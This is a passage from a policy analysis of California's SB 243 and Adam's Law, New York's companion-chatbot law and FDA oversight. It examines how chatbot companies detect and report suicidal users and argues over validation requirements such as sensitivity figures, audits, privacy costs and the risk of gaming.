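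The first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars companies from offering such a chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

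SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether it requires validation. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. A company could argue that a classifier designed with clinicians' advice is evidence-based even if nobody has measured how many at-risk users it misses. People injured by a violation can sue, so a court may eventually have to decide what the phrase means.

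The annual report won't show how accurate the detection is, because the law restricts it to the listed information, which doesn't include accuracy. The number of notices counts true and false alarms together. In the earlier example of a million user-weeks, Verily's filter would trigger 9,473 notices and OpenAI's moderation model 1,626, although the same 1,500 users would be at risk in both cases. A reader of the two reports might think that one product had nearly six times as many suicidal users as the other.

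The count also does not show whether the notices helped. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, submit to regular third-party audits and publish a summary of the findings, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. The legislature removed the audit and frequency-reporting requirements before the bill became law.

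The second law, SB 1119, reintroduced audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its obligations begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to companies that allow children to use their chatbots. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations and describe the methods. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why.

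Independent auditors must examine each company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, though companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditors' report must include documentation of the tests used to check whether safety measures work. An auditor could reasonably ask for a sensitivity figure as part of that documentation, but the law does not require it. Reports sent to the Attorney General are confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary.

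Adam's Law requires representative sampling for one kind of test. Every two years, companies must test with "representative samples of child users and parents" whether people can find and use the safety features. The law has no similar requirement for the software that decides whether a child is in danger. When a company judges the danger of suicide or self-harm to be real and immediate, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a quick way to contact a crisis line, or do both. (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the text allows either.) A company whose software never recognises such danger would seldom have to do anything under this provision.

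Some parts of Adam's Law could make a validation study easier. Companies must determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will largely do this by receiving one of four age brackets from the phone's operating system. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for 13- to 15-year-olds. Companies must also keep relevant conversations for at least three years if they learn that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on conversations with the chatbot. Those records could reveal ways of expressing distress that the software overlooks, but they can't provide a miss rate because they are selected for the worst outcomes rather than drawn from a sample of users.

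### New York, the FDA and the industry

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and for referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It is more explicit than SB 243 about detection. But it does not define an "expression" of self-harm or specify what is reasonable beyond making the referral, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It is unclear whether a companion app would be making reasonable efforts if its detector missed 58% of crises, as OpenAI's moderation model did on Verily's messages.

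The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long reviewed accuracy studies because it regulates diagnostic tests. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, but the committee can only give advice. The larger obstacle is the definition of a medical device, which generally depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to diagnose or treat any condition, and other makers of general-purpose chatbots can do the same. A small company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may therefore have to produce clinical evidence, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot used by far more suicidal people does not.

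Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device.

Industry guidance is at an earlier stage. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. In the primer for the meeting, Saltz and Leibowicz write that chatbots lack clinical validation and shared standards. They say the industry has yet to agree on several points, including how to identify suicidal thoughts, when to involve human services and how to measure safety over time. The primer is voluntary. It also reports that clinicians disagree about whether to assign people risk levels at all, since someone labelled low-risk may act on suicidal thoughts soon afterwards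 and someone labelled high-risk may be harmed by the care that follows.

Companies have so far published descriptions of their systems rather than measurements. Anthropic's protocol closely follows the topics in SB 243, and its section headed "Evidence-based Methods" refers to in-house expertise, outside partners, established frameworks and best practices. Anthropic writes that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but gives no accuracy figures in the protocol. Its banner is also meant for novelists and for users who ask how to help someone else in distress. If Anthropic counts every banner in its annual report, its total will therefore not be comparable with that of a company that counts only users who seem suicidal themselves.

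OpenAI has published more numbers, including its estimated base rates and its scores on hard conversations, but neither measures sensitivity or specificity in detecting users at risk. Zuromski and colleagues point out that chatbot companies can develop a product and then the metrics for judging it.

### The case against strict requirements

The most obvious objection is cost, but it is a weak one for a large company. According to the California Assembly's analysis of Adam's Law, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome, and another group argued that they would fall disproportionately on startups. Reading 135,000 user-weeks at five minutes each would take clinicians about 11,300 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.1 million before second readings and interviews, or about 0.2% of the revenue threshold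 for the audits.

The objection is much stronger for a small company, and money would not solve the problem. An app with 20,000 weekly users would have about 30 at risk in a given week, only enough to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within about 8 points. The company could buy a classifier validated elsewhere, but its users might write quite differently from those in the original study.

Privacy is a harder problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply with SB 243, even without a validation study. Under the protocol above, clinicians would also read the conversations of 135,000 people, nearly all of them in no danger, and the study would create a file of results that a hacker or a court could obtain. Redacting the conversations and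 reading them on the company's own computers would reduce the risk, as would enriched sampling, which exposes fewer people. But a legislature that required such studies would still be taking a little privacy from some users to make others safer, and it should make that choice openly.

The third objection is that models change faster than researchers can finish a study. OpenAI's default model can change several times in a year, so two years is a long time between audits. This is a good reason not to rely on a single certificate, but a weaker reason not to measure, because engineers can rerun a classifier on stored conversations after every update, and the company can keep the same classifier when it replaces the chatbot. Adam's Law already links new risk assessments to substantial modifications, so lawmakers evidently thought that some checking could keep pace with releases.

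A legal minimum could also backfire. If the law required only a sensitivity of 95%, a company could comply by lowering its threshold until it flagged a large share of its users. If the law required a high PPV, the company could flag only the most blatant messages. Even if the law set a minimum for both, the results would depend on the test cases, and companies would have an incentive to choose easy ones. A requirement to publish the two-by-two table and how the users were sampled would be harder to game, and it would let companies set different thresholds for showing a banner and for calling a relative.

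Publication may discourage companies from looking for at-risk users their models missed, because counting them creates evidence for lawsuits. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition already limit what AI companies share with one another. Legislators could make companies more willing to look by limiting the use of validation results in court, but bereaved families might then lose the best evidence of what a company knew.
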